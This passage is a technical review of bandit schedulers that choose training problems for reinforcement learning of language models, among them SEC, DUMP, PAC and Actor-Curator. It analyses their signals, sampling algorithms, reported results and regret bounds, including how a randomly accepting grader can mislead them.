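| AIME 2024 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.175 |

SEC did better than random order in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Its clearest gains were on the harder puzzles with the smaller model. With that model, random order did better only on the trained levels of ARC-1D, by 0.001. With the larger model, random order did better on the harder levels of Countdown and ARC-1D and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle hard problems and needs a curriculum less.

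The gains on AIME, a difficult high-school competition with only 30 problems, are large in relative terms. The smaller model improved by 33 percent, but its rise from 0.075 to 0.100 amounts to less than one problem. The results also include no measure of spread across runs, so differences of one or two points may be chance. With the smaller model, training in a fixed order from easy to hard did much worse on Countdown, scoring 0.551 on the trained levels and 0.321 on the harder one.

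Each score comes from the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest accuracy during the run. Scoring only that checkpoint can hide a benefit of scheduling. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on all three puzzles at once, with nine arms, accuracy on the harder Countdown level collapsed midway under random order but stayed stable under SEC. Yet the best checkpoints scored 0.418 under random order and 0.428 under SEC. The gains on the harder levels of the other puzzles were larger, from 0.254 to 0.312 on Zebra and from 0.251 to 0.327 on ARC-1D.

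DUMP uses the same signal with a different sampling rule. Wang and colleagues tested it on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Each of the 12 arms held puzzles with a different number of characters, from 3 to 14. DUMP learned faster than uniform sampling and ended with higher scores on every arm. It began with small puzzles and moved to larger ones without anyone setting the order.

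On a mixture of 15 logic datasets, the results were less consistent. DUMP did better on nine, worse on four and the same on two. Wang and colleagues report that the average score rose from 0.90 to 1.17, on a scale where a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1.5. Their 15 individual scores for DUMP average 1.02, so the gain was less than half the size they state. On five mathematics datasets, the average rose from −0.59 to −0.43, and the whole gain came from two groups of older AIME problems.

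### A grader that accepts at random

The main weakness of absolute advantage is that scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the answers. Suppose a faulty grader accepts half of all rollouts at random. The success rate stays at 0.5 whatever the learner does, so the absolute advantage stays at its maximum of 1.0 for the whole run. A real task on which the learner succeeds 90 percent of the time, and could still improve, gets 0.6.

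SEC turns the signals into sampling probabilities with a softmax, which makes each arm's probability proportional to e^(signal/temperature). At a temperature of 0.2 and with only these two arms, the random task gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88 percent of the draws. The real task would get more as its success rate fell toward 0.5, but never more than half of the draws.

These figures assume large groups of rollouts. With eight rollouts per problem, the average signal is about 0.93 for the random task and 0.42 for the real one. The signal drops more for the real task because a learner with a success rate of 0.9 gets all eight rollouts right 43 percent of the time, and every advantage in the group is then zero. The random task's share rises to 93 percent.

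Training on the random task wastes rollouts and adds noise to the parameters. The accepted answers are no better than the rejected ones, so the updates average zero, but each one still moves the parameters in a random direction. A larger batch reduces a similar bias in prediction gain, but not the bias in absolute advantage, because the program takes the absolute value of each advantage before averaging.

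A partly random grader can also cause this, such as software tests that sometimes fail for no reason or a grading model that gives different verdicts on the same answer. Even a perfect grader can produce a misleading signal on multiple-choice questions. A learner that guesses at random among four options has a success rate of 0.25 and an absolute advantage of 0.87. Training can teach it the answers to those questions, but not necessarily how to answer new ones. Grader errors that the learner can discover and exploit are a separate problem, because exploiting them raises the success rate.

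The random grader is a version of the noisy-television problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations it had failed to predict. They put a television in its maze and let the agent switch to a random channel. The picture never became predictable, so watching it kept producing reward, and the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), by Hou, An and Du, proposes rewarding the improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error. This is the idea behind Oudeyer and colleagues' learning progress, and a scheduler applies it by using the slope of the success rate as its signal.

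A signal can also select something different from what its designers intended. Some methods for choosing training environments try to maximise regret, which they define as the gap between the learner's result and the best possible result. Nobody knows the best possible result, so the methods estimate the gap. In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found that these estimates correlated with the success rate, p, and not with regret. As a result, the learner spent much of its training on environments it had already mastered. Selecting environments by learnability, p(1 − p), worked better in several settings with pass-or-fail outcomes. This corrects the preference for mastered tasks, but a task graded by coin flip would still have the highest possible learnability.

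Before a long run, trainers can check for this with a short trial that includes an arm graded by coin flip. If the scheduler gives that arm more than an equal share of the rollouts, it will probably also give too many to any real arm whose grader is unreliable.

### Adding the slope to the advantage

A large advantage doesn't show that the learner is improving, so Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, combine it with the slope of the reward. For each arm, their program averages the absolute advantage over the last 16 steps and fits a straight line to the arm's mean reward over the same steps. It divides each slope by the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, which gives a normalised slope between −1 and 1. The signal is:

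**(1 + normalised slope) × absolute advantage**

The PAC paper compares PAC with random sampling and with its own implementations of SEC and DUMP, using mathematics, code and knights-and-knaves puzzles as the three arms. The table gives averages over three runs. The math column averages MATH500, AMC and AIME, and the last column averages math, code and logic.

| Model and method | MATH500 | Math | Code | Logic | Average |
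|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random | 0.727 | 0.450 | 0.217 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
| 7B, SEC | 0.535 | 0.352 | 0.214 | 0.851 | 0.472 |
| 7B, DUMP | 0.745 | 0.380 | 0.208 | 0.873 | 0.487 |
| 7B, PAC | 0.734 | 0.446 | 0.218 | 0.888 | 0.517 |
| 32B, random | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.247 | 0.923 | 0.556 |
| 32B, SEC | 0.820 | 0.545 | 0.236 | 0.952 | 0.578 |
| 32B, DUMP | 0.833 | 0.559 | 0.250 | 0.957 | 0.589 |
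| 32B, PAC | 0.822 | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.977 | 0.600 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, SEC scored much worse than random sampling on MATH500 (0.535 against 0.727) and much better on logic (0.851 against 0.640). These scores are consistent with the scheduler using too many rollouts on the logic puzzles. The average score rose, so a trainer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss in mathematics.

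The signal can't be the whole explanation, because DUMP uses the same one and scored 0.745 on MATH500, though it fell far behind on AMC (0.288 against 0.489 for random sampling). With the 32-billion-parameter model, the MATH500 result was reversed, with SEC scoring 0.820 and random sampling 0.648. The 0.648 is strange because the smaller model scored 0.727 with the same random sampling. One of the baselines may have had a problem unrelated to scheduling.

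PAC had the highest average with both models. With the smaller model, its whole advantage over random sampling came from logic, and its math and code scores were nearly the same. With the larger model, it beat random sampling in all three subjects, but its average was only 0.011 above DUMP's, and the standard deviations across runs were 0.011 and 0.014. PAC also led on the hardest levels of Countdown, Zebra and ARC, averaging 0.302 with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.267 for SEC and 0.255 for random sampling.

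#### How much the slope contributed

Yu and colleagues tried to measure the value of each part of PAC by removing it. Without the slope, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.517 to 0.472. The scores for this version match SEC's on all five benchmarks to three decimal places. An exact match is very unlikely because the two methods are supposed to have different sampling rules, so these scores were probably copied from the SEC result. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slope.

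In this test, the slope alone did nearly as well as the full method, which combines it with the absolute advantage. The slope alone averaged 0.502, which was 0.015 lower, a difference of about one standard deviation across runs.

An appendix to the paper argues that the slope prevented PAC from training too much on logic. After 50 steps of even sampling, logic received about 60 percent of the rollouts until step 200, then 35 percent, and about 25 percent by the end. Yu and colleagues say that the advantage on logic fell by roughly half and stayed comparable to that on math and code, so a scheduler using advantage alone would have continued to oversample it. Their own figures show a different pattern:

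| Steps | Logic's share of rollouts | Advantage, logic | Advantage, math | Advantage, code | Normalised slope, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–100 | 58% | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 101–150 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 151–200 | 59% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 201–250 | 35% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 351–400 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The advantage on logic fell by three quarters, to half the advantage on code and less than half that on math. From step 201 on, advantage alone would have ranked logic last. Between steps 151 and 200, it would have ranked math slightly above logic, but the slope raised the signal for logic from 0.34 to about 0.39, above the 0.37 for math, and so prolonged the preference for logic. These figures don't support the explanation in the appendix, though they come from a run with PAC, and a run with SEC may have gone differently.

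The late slopes also appear to be mostly noise. The absolute values of the three normalised slopes add up to 1 at every step, unless the program has set some to zero for lack of data. Yet the slopes averaged only 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 over the last 50 steps, which is possible only if they kept switching between positive and negative. Normalising amplifies the noise, because slopes that are all close to zero still become large fractions when divided by their sum.

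The length of the window matters for the same reason. On the harder puzzle levels, windows of 16 and 32 steps gave averages of 0.302 and 0.296, compared with 0.255 for random sampling. A window of 4 steps did worse than random sampling, at 0.238, because a short window picks up noise. Windows of 128 steps or more also did worse, at 0.244 or less, because they react too late.

#### PAC's formula on the random task

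The random task has an absolute advantage of 1.0 and an average slope of zero, so its signal is (1 + 0) × 1.0 = 1.0. Suppose there are also eight real arms, each with an absolute advantage of 0.6 and all improving at the same rate. Each real arm has a normalised slope of 1/8, so its signal is (1 + 1/8) × 0.6 = 0.675. The random task has the highest signal, although it is the only arm on which the learner makes no progress.

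The formula fails because the arms share a fixed total of normalised slope. A single improving arm would have a slope of 1 and a signal of 1.2, enough to beat the random task, but two equally improving arms would each have a signal of 0.9 and lose to it. The slope helps each arm less as the learner improves on more of them, so PAC only partly repairs the fault in absolute advantage.

Using the slope alone would give the random task an average signal of zero. Yu and colleagues' ablation suggests that this might do little harm, at least with three arms and 256 problems per step. With many arms, each gets fewer rollouts, so its slope is noisier. In that case, a trainer could use the slope only where it is clearly larger than its standard error.

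### Estimating the policy improvement

*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an update raises the learner's expected score on a problem, using rollouts from before the update. It divides each rollout's probability after the update by its probability before it, multiplies this ratio by the rollout's advantage, and averages the results. The advantage is the rollout's score minus the average score, without the division by the standard deviation.

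Suppose the grader accepts four of eight rollouts, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.5 and each rejected one −0.5. After the update, each accepted rollout is 10 percent more probable and each rejected one 10 percent less. The estimated rise in the success rate is (4 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.5)/8 = 0.05, or five percentage points. This estimate doesn't need earlier measurements, which the slope requires. It also depends on what the update did, whereas absolute advantage does not.

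Gu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true improvement on average, but their proof treats the updated model as fixed while averaging over the possible rollouts. In the actual method, the updated model depends on those rollouts because the learner has just trained on them. The estimate can therefore have the same in-sample bias as prediction gain.

A short calculation gives the size of the bias for a small gradient step on one problem. Let ĝ be the gradient computed from a group of rollouts, ḡ its average over all possible groups, V the variance of ĝ, and α the learning rate.

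- The update changes the parameters by αĝ.
- Each rollout's probability ratio becomes about 1 + α(ĝ·s), where s is the gradient of the log of that rollout's probability.
- Multiplying by the advantages and averaging leaves α‖ĝ‖², because the advantages average zero and the average of advantage × s is ĝ.

**average estimate = α‖ḡ‖² + αV = true improvement + α × gradient variance**

The estimate can't be negative in this case, so the learner appears to improve on every problem. With a coin-flip grader, the update makes the accepted rollouts more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The estimated improvement is αV, but the learner would do no better on fresh rollouts.

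The bias should be smaller in practice, because Gu and colleagues update on 256 problems at once. Each problem contributes only 1/256 of the update that the program scores on that problem's rollouts. If the other 255 problems teach related skills, together they produce a real improvement that can outweigh the bias, though not on a coin-flip problem, where they don't help. The bias is most serious when the problems have little in common, because the estimate then mostly measures each problem's effect on its own rollouts.

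Splitting the rollouts would remove the bias. With eight per problem, the trainer could compute the update from six and the signal from the other two, but both would be noisier. Drawing fresh rollouts for the signal would avoid the added noise but take more computation. Gu and colleagues report neither variant and don't measure the bias.

#### Results

Gu and colleagues trained a small language model, called the curator, to predict from a problem's text how it would score on the signal. The curator can therefore choose individual problems instead of choosing among a few large arms. They compared the method with uniform sampling, SEC and a method that selects problems with a predicted success rate near 0.5. The learner was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the scores are the highest accuracy, in percent, within 100 training steps.

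| Test | Uniform | SEC | Success rate near 0.5 | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Zebra, hard subset | 30.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 34.5 |
| ARC-1D | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| ARC-1D, hard subset | 19.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 31.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Actor-Curator did best on every test in the table except MATH500, where uniform sampling scored two points higher. Its largest gains were on ARC-1D. On AIME, the difference between 23.3 and 30.0 percent is two problems out of 30. SEC did worse than uniform sampling on both hard subsets, MATH500 and AIME, so its advantage in Chen and colleagues' tests did not fully carry over to this setup.

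The comparison mixes the effect of the signal with the effect of the curator, which can select individual problems. Gu and colleagues separated the two by giving the curator absolute advantage as its signal instead of policy improvement, and it performed worse. This is the best evidence in these papers that policy improvement is the better signal. But a program could check the answers to the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show how well policy improvement works when the grader is unreliable.

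They also found that Actor-Curator produced larger gradients than uniform sampling, and took this as a sign that the problems it selected were more informative. Larger gradients are weak evidence of this, because random scores also produce them. Running the curator and computing the signal added 9 to 19 percent to training time, depending on the model and dataset.

### How many rollouts a difficulty estimate needs

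Learnability and absolute advantage both depend on the success rate, which the program can only estimate from a few rollouts. With a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for 8 rollouts and 0.13 for 16. Errors do more damage at success rates near 0 or 1, because the program may wrongly treat a problem as useless for training. For example, a learner with a success rate of 0.05 fails all eight attempts 66 percent of the time, which makes the problem look impossible.

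The standard error of the estimated success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so getting it down to about 0.03 takes 256 rollouts. At eight rollouts per visit, the learner would have to train on the same problem 32 times, and its success rate would change long before then.

Averages over an arm are much more reliable than estimates for single problems, because errors on different problems partly cancel. An arm that supplies 32 problems with eight rollouts each has 256 rollouts in one step. But averaging does not remove errors in the same direction. With n rollouts per problem, the estimate of p(1 − p) averages (n − 1)/n times the true value. This factor is the same for every success rate, so it doesn't change how learnability ranks the arms. Absolute advantage, however, shrinks more for success rates near 0 or 1 than for those near 0.5, so using few rollouts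 per problem pushes the scheduler further toward problems of medium difficulty.

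## Choosing the arms and the bandit algorithm

The trainer has to divide the data into arms before a scheduler can choose among them. Most of the schedulers described so far use existing categories, such as datasets, subjects or difficulty levels. For data without difficulty labels, Chen and colleagues suggest sorting problems by the learner's success rate before training, or asking a stronger language model to rate them.

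### Coarse and fine arms

A scheduler that works with categories treats all the problems in an arm alike. If the model has mastered half the problems in an arm and can't solve any of the others, the arm still has a pooled success rate of 0.5, so the program has to compute the signal for each problem before averaging.

A scheduler that uses average absolute advantage can rank an arm too low when it contains a few useful problems among many useless ones. Suppose a geometry arm has 450 problems that the learner always solves, 450 that it never solves and 100 that it solves half the time. The arm's average absolute advantage is 0.10. An algebra arm on which the learner succeeds 5 percent of the time on every problem gets 0.44, so the scheduler ranks algebra higher. If the trainer had split geometry into three difficulty levels, the middle level would have scored 1.0 and ranked first. Yu and colleagues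 identify this limitation in PAC, which has a single mathematics arm and cannot exploit differences in difficulty within it.

Dividing the problems into finer arms leaves fewer measurements for each arm. If a batch of 256 problems is shared evenly, each arm gets about 85 problems per step with 3 arms, 28 with 9 and 5 with 50. There is no agreed way to settle this trade-off, even for the same puzzles. Yu and colleagues put knights-and-knaves puzzles with three, four and five characters into one arm, while Wang and colleagues used a separate arm for each number of characters.

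The number of problems in an arm also matters, because a bandit does not account for it. PAC's logic arm had only 2,700 puzzles, compared with 11,499 problems in its mathematics arm. The sampling shares reported by Yu and colleagues imply that the learner saw each puzzle about 15 times over 400 steps and each mathematics problem fewer than 3 times. This did no visible harm, since PAC scored best among the schedulers on new puzzles with six characters. So much repetition would be riskier in supervised training, where the learner can memorise the answers.

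### Scoring each problem with a network

The finest division makes every problem its own arm, but then the program can't measure each arm directly. Gu and colleagues trained on sets of 30,000 puzzles, and 100 steps of 256 problems make only 25,600 draws. If the program kept a separate estimate for each puzzle, many puzzles would still have no data at the end of the run, and most of the others would have been drawn only once.

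Actor-Curator therefore replaces the table with a curator, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. What the curator learns from one problem carries over to problems with similar text. Scoring the whole collection at every step would be too slow, so the program draws a random set of candidates, scores them with the curator, and picks the training problems with probabilities proportional to the scores. Gu and colleagues found that the curator's size made little difference in the long run.

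Actor-Curator's lead over the category-based SEC doesn't show how much finer arms help, because the two methods also use different signals. A drawback of the curator is that its network scores every problem, even kinds for which it has no data on the learner's attempts, whereas an empty entry in a table makes missing data obvious.

### Arms from the learner's own representation

McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, take a middle course. They arrange the problems in a tree, with broad types near the root, narrower types below them and single problems at the ends. The tree requires no labels:

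1. The program runs the learner once on each problem and averages the activations in one of its middle layers. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for problems the learner processes in similar ways.
2. It compresses the embeddings and groups them with a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. It repeats this inside each cluster, and stops when it finds no further structure or the clusters become too small.

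To fill one place in the batch, the scheduler starts at the root of the tree. At each level, it draws a random value for each branch from the current probability distribution for that branch's signal, then follows the branch with the highest value, until it reaches a single problem. After the rollouts, it updates the distribution for that problem and then those for the branches above it, so results on one problem also affect whether its neighbours are chosen. The random draws keep the batch varied, because they tend to send different places to different branches when several look equally good.

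The method assumes that problems with similar embeddings respond similarly to training, which McKenzie and colleagues offer as a guiding intuition. Their signal is a form of learnability, but after comparing sampling strategies, they conclude that difficulty alone is not enough for good results on the final tests. A strategy can choose problems with a strong signal but cover few types, or cover many types with little relevance to the tests. They also propose a variant that favours the parts of the tree most relevant to the target.

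### Five algorithms

The algorithms differ mainly in how they explore and how they discard old evidence.

| Algorithm | Used in | How it explores | How it limits old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3.S | Graves and colleagues | Fixed share of even draws | Moves some weight between arms every round |
| Softmax over a moving average | SEC | Temperature | Shrinks old signals at each update |
| Upper confidence bound | DUMP | Bonus for arms with few samples | Keeps the last 300 values per arm |
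| Thompson sampling | PAC | Random draws from its beliefs | Adds uncertainty at every step |
| Online mirror descent | Actor-Curator | Minimum probability and random candidates | Stops any arm from falling too far behind |

#### Exp3 and Exp3.S

Exp3 makes no assumption about how payoffs change. It keeps a weight Wᵢ for each arm i, and all the weights start equal.

1. The scheduler picks arm i with probability πᵢ = Wᵢ / (sum of all weights).
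2. It divides the payoff r by that probability.
3. It multiplies Wᵢ by e^(ηr/πᵢ), where η is the step size, and leaves the other weights alone.

Dividing each payoff by the probability of picking that arm corrects for unequal sampling. If the scheduler picks an arm once in 400 rounds, each payoff counts 400 times, so on average the arm gets the same total credit as if it were picked every round.

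Exp3 aims to do as well as the single best arm over the whole run, which is the wrong aim when the best arm keeps changing. Exp3.S, the version that Graves and colleagues used, makes two changes. It gives a share ε of the draws to even sampling, so that with N arms the probability becomes:

**πᵢ = (1 − ε) × Wᵢ / (sum of all weights) + ε/N**

After the update in step 3, it also takes a share α of every arm's weight and divides it equally among the other arms:

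**new Wᵢ = (1 − α) × Wᵢ + α × (sum of the other arms' weights) / (N − 1)**

An arm that has fallen far behind thus gets some weight back and can recover faster.

Graves and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and η to 0.001. With 20 arms, as in their question-answering experiment, the rarest arm has a probability of 0.05/20, or 1 in 400. A payoff of 1 on that arm counts as 400 and multiplies its weight by e^0.4, or about 1.49. A payoff of −1 would cut the weight by a third. On an arm with 95 percent of the draws, a payoff of 1 raises the weight by only 0.1 percent, so one noisy measurement on the rarest arm has about as much influence as 380 measurements on the common one.

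The step size also has to suit the length of the run. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other 19 always give −1, and the run lasts 500 rounds. With a step size of 0.001, the good arm's final weight is only about 2.7 times that of each other arm, so it gets at most 12 percent of the draws. Graves and colleagues had long runs with small batches that took little compute. A reinforcement-learning run with a few hundred steps needs a much larger step size, or many separate draws per step.

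The choice of α = 1/t, where t is the round number, makes the scheduler forget more and more slowly. An arm's lead in weight at round 10,000 takes until about round 20,000 to halve, and a lead at round 100,000 takes until about round 200,000. A constant α would suit a learner that still changes quickly late in the run.

#### Rescaling the signal

The right step size also depends on the size of the payoffs, so Graves and colleagues rescale them to lie between −1 and 1. They keep a random sample of all the raw payoffs so far and find the sample's 20th and 80th percentiles. Payoffs below the 20th percentile become −1, those above the 80th become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly. This limits the influence of extreme payoffs and lets the same step size work for signals measured on different scales.

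The rule distinguishes poorly between arms when progress slows, because the sample covers the whole run. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0.02 and 0.10 for 80,000 rounds and then drop to between 0.001 and 0.01. For the next 20,000 rounds, the new payoffs make up less than a fifth of the history, so they all lie below the 20th percentile and become −1. The rule then treats an arm with a payoff of 0.01 the same as one with a payoff of 0.001, although the first is ten times as useful. At round 160,000, the 20th percentile has fallen to about 0.005, but the 80th is still about 0.07, so the best arm gets −0.83 and the worst gets −1.

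If every payoff is −1, all the weights shrink at the same average rate, so their relative sizes stay roughly as they were when the payoffs dropped, apart from random changes and the slow redistribution of weight.

Taking the percentiles from only recent payoffs, such as the last few thousand, would keep the arms distinguishable. But if all the arms no longer produce progress, this rescaling stretches the remaining noise over the full range from −1 to 1. The raw payoffs are therefore worth recording too, because the rescaled ones can't show that progress has ended.

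#### Softmax over a moving average

SEC uses a simpler rule. After each step, it updates the estimate Q of every arm that contributed problems to the batch:

**new Q = a × signal + (1 − a) × old Q**

Here a is the averaging rate. For each place in the next batch, the scheduler samples an arm from a softmax over these estimates. The rule is easy to implement, and one batch can contain several arms.

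The temperature determines how strongly the scheduler favors arms with higher estimates. The table gives the shares of three arms with estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Temperature | Share at 0.9 | Share at 0.6 | Share at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in all the main experiments with their smaller model, and between 0.2 and 1.0 with the larger one. Absolute advantage is at most 1.0 with pass-or-fail scores, so with three arms and a temperature of 1.0, no arm can get more than 58 percent of the draws. SEC's clearest gains were with the smaller model, so they came from sampling the arms fairly evenly. In the mathematics experiment, the baseline followed the dataset's unequal mix of difficulty levels, while SEC at this temperature stays fairly close to an equal mix. Part of any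 difference between their results could come from evening out the levels.

A moving average reduces the weight of an arm's old evidence only when that arm is updated. At a rate of 0.1, the weight halves in about 6.6 updates, and at SEC's usual rate of 0.5 it halves in one. If the scheduler trains on one arm per round and picks a certain arm once every 400 rounds, 6.6 updates take about 2,600 rounds. The estimate for an arm that is never picked stays the same.

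This can leave a hard arm without training long after the learner is ready for it. Suppose the learner fails every problem in a hard arm at the start, so that arm's estimate is 0, and the only other arm's estimate is 0.9. At a temperature of 0.2, the hard arm gets about 3 problems in each batch of 256, which is enough to detect a change fairly soon. At 0.1, it gets one problem about every 32 batches.

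SEC also gives an arm's latest signal the same weight whether it comes from 1 problem or 200, so at a rate of 0.5, a single unusual problem can replace half of a rarely chosen arm's estimate.

#### Upper confidence bounds

DUMP adds a bonus to the estimates of arms that it has sampled less. Let n be the number of samples from all arms so far and nⱼ the number from arm j. The scheduler repeats three steps:

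1. It averages the last 300 absolute advantages from each arm.
2. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln(n + 1) / (nⱼ + 1)) to each average.
3. It turns the totals into sampling probabilities using a softmax with a temperature of 0.1.

The sum of the average and the bonus is an upper confidence bound, a value that the arm's true payoff is unlikely to exceed. The bonus is useful when arms have had very different amounts of training. With 12 arms and 128 problems per step, an arm that gets an even share of the problems has about 1,070 samples after 100 steps and a bonus of 0.13. An arm with only 50 samples has a bonus of 0.61, which makes the scheduler over 100 times more likely to pick it than the first arm if their averages are equal.

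But the bonus depends on the number of samples from the whole run, while the average covers only recent ones. Suppose the scheduler takes those 1,070 samples in the first 100 steps and then doesn't choose the arm for 900 steps. The bonus rises only from 0.13 to 0.15, although the average is now 900 steps old. In a standard sliding-window version, the average and the bonus both use only recent samples, so the bonus of an unused arm grows until the scheduler chooses it again.

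The 300 values also cover only about 19 problems, because each problem contributes 16 rollouts. Those problems span less than two steps for an arm with an even share of the draws and about 15 steps for an arm with 1 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested the softmax by replacing it with a rule that always picks the arm with the highest total. After 100 steps, the replacement scored −0.91 and −1.38 on the puzzles with 13 and 14 characters, compared with −0.66 and −1.16 for the softmax. They report that the replacement rule settled on one arm early and failed to adapt.

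#### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the scheduler keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payoff and picks arms by drawing from these distributions. PAC uses a normal distribution whose mean μ starts at 0 and whose variance σ² starts at 1.

1. For each place in the batch, the scheduler draws one value per arm and picks the arm with the highest.
2. After the learner's update, it computes each arm's signal u. It also computes ρ, the arm's number of problems in the batch divided by the number under even sampling.
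3. It updates the mean to (μ/σ² + ρu) / (1/σ² + ρ).
4. It updates the variance to 1 / (1/σ² + ρ) + 0.02.

A signal from many problems therefore moves the mean more than a signal from few, unlike in SEC. If the scheduler doesn't choose an arm, ρ is zero and the mean doesn't change, but the variance rises by 0.02 per step. The wider distribution makes a high sample more likely, so the scheduler eventually returns to the arm.

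The amount of added variance determines how much PAC explores. For an arm with an even share of the draws, the variance settles at about 0.15 (a standard deviation of 0.39), and each new signal then moves the mean 13 percent of the way toward that signal. When two arms have signals of 0.9 and 0, the weaker arm still gets about 9 percent of the draws, compared with 1.1 percent under a softmax with a temperature of 0.2. For steps 51 to 100 of the published run, the recorded signals imply a share of somewhat over 60 percent for logic, reasonably close to the 58 percent that Yu and colleagues report.

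They also tested PAC with a softmax instead of Thompson sampling, and the average score fell from 0.517 to 0.496. The fall may be real, but their explanation, that the softmax quickly concentrated on a few arms, doesn't fit the formula they give. Its temperature of 1 is too high to concentrate the draws that quickly. With the signals from the PAC run, the softmax would have given logic 43 percent of the draws in steps 51 to 100, less than Thompson sampling did, and about 30 percent at the end.

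McKenzie and colleagues also use Thompson sampling, but their scheduler discards more old evidence when a result is surprising. It measures surprise, s, as the distance between the new signal and the expected one, in standard deviations, and multiplies the weight of the old evidence by e^(−s²). Suppose the expected signal is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the old evidence counts as five observations. A new signal of 0.70 moves the expectation only to 0.78. A signal of 0.40 moves it to 0.43, almost erasing the old evidence.

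The scheduler can therefore react within one visit when a problem becomes too easy, but chance can trigger the same reaction. If the learner solves a problem half the time, the grader accepts exactly one or exactly seven rollouts in an average of one in 16 groups of eight. The signal for such a group is only 0.44 out of a maximum of 1.

#### Online mirror descent

Actor-Curator's algorithm looks for new sampling probabilities that increase the expected payoff without moving far from the old ones. The program estimates the payoff of each problem it used by dividing the signal by the probability of choosing that problem, as in Exp3. It then maximises:

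**η × (expected payoff under the new probabilities) − (distance between the new and old probabilities)**

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a table of probabilities, the solution is the Exp3 update with a fixed minimum probability for every problem. The update multiplies each probability by e^(η × estimated payoff) and rescales them to sum to 1.

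Writing the update this way lets the trainer replace the table with a neural network, because the two terms can serve as the network's training loss. In the practical version, Gu and colleagues replace the distance term with a clip, so changing a problem's probability by more than a set factor in one update doesn't improve the loss further. With a limit of 1.2, for example, an update that would otherwise multiply a probability by 1.49 stops near 1.2. This reduces the influence of a single measurement on a rarely chosen problem.

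They also trained a curator to predict the signal directly and used a softmax to turn its predictions into probabilities. This curator did worse than the mirror-descent version.

#### Comparing algorithms that use the same signal

Yu and colleagues' experiments directly compare two algorithms, because SEC and DUMP both use absolute advantage. DUMP had slightly higher averages on mathematics, code and logic, but SEC was ahead on the hardest puzzle levels, by 0.012 with the smaller model and 0.007 with the larger one. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

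The algorithms did affect which levels benefited. With the 3-billion-parameter model, DUMP scored 0.732 on the easiest puzzles, while SEC scored 0.643, barely above random sampling at 0.637. On the hard level, DUMP and SEC scored almost the same, 0.412 and 0.413. An average over levels, or a score on the hardest level alone, would not show where the algorithms differed.

### What regret bounds promise

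Papers on bandit schedulers often include a regret bound, a limit on how much payoff the algorithm can lose compared with a better sequence of choices. The simplest kind compares the algorithm with always choosing the best single arm. Wang and colleagues prove that this regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but they assume fixed payoffs and a scheduler that always picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The proof doesn't apply to DUMP, because its payoffs change and it picks arms with a softmax. Even if the proof did apply, it would only compare DUMP with training on one dataset for the whole run, which is rarely a good plan.

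Dynamic regret compares the scheduler with the best arm in each round. Gu and colleagues bound Actor-Curator's dynamic regret at order T^(2/3) V^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds and V is the total drift. The total drift is the largest change in any arm's payoff from one round to the next, summed over all rounds.

A scheduler that starts afresh after every block of D rounds shows where this expression comes from. Ignoring constants:

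- Learning which arm is best costs about √D per block, or T/√D over all T/D blocks.
- Within a block, the payoffs drift away from what the scheduler has learned, which costs about D × V over the run.
- The sum is smallest when D is about (T/V)^(2/3), and both costs are then T^(2/3) V^(1/3).

For payoffs between 0 and 1, a run of T = 1,000 rounds with a total drift of V = 1 has a bound of 100, or 0.10 per round, and the best block length is 100 rounds. With V = 10, the bound is 0.22 per round and the best block length is about 22 rounds. If the payoffs drift at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, so the bound per round doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

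The theorem also assumes a simpler method than the one in the experiments, with an unbiased signal, exact updates and no clipping. Its stated order leaves out the number of arms, but with 30,000 problems as arms and only 25,600 draws, the program can't try every arm even once.

#### Regret in the signal

A regret bound limits how much of the signal the algorithm loses. If the signal is a poor proxy for the target, an algorithm with lower regret can produce a worse schedule. For example, when the signal is absolute advantage, an arm that the grader scores by coin flip often has the highest signal, so reducing regret means training on that arm more.

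#### Payoffs that depend on earlier choices

Regret is usually defined as the difference between what the scheduler earned and what other choices would have earned if the payoffs had stayed the same. But other choices would have changed the learner and therefore the payoffs.

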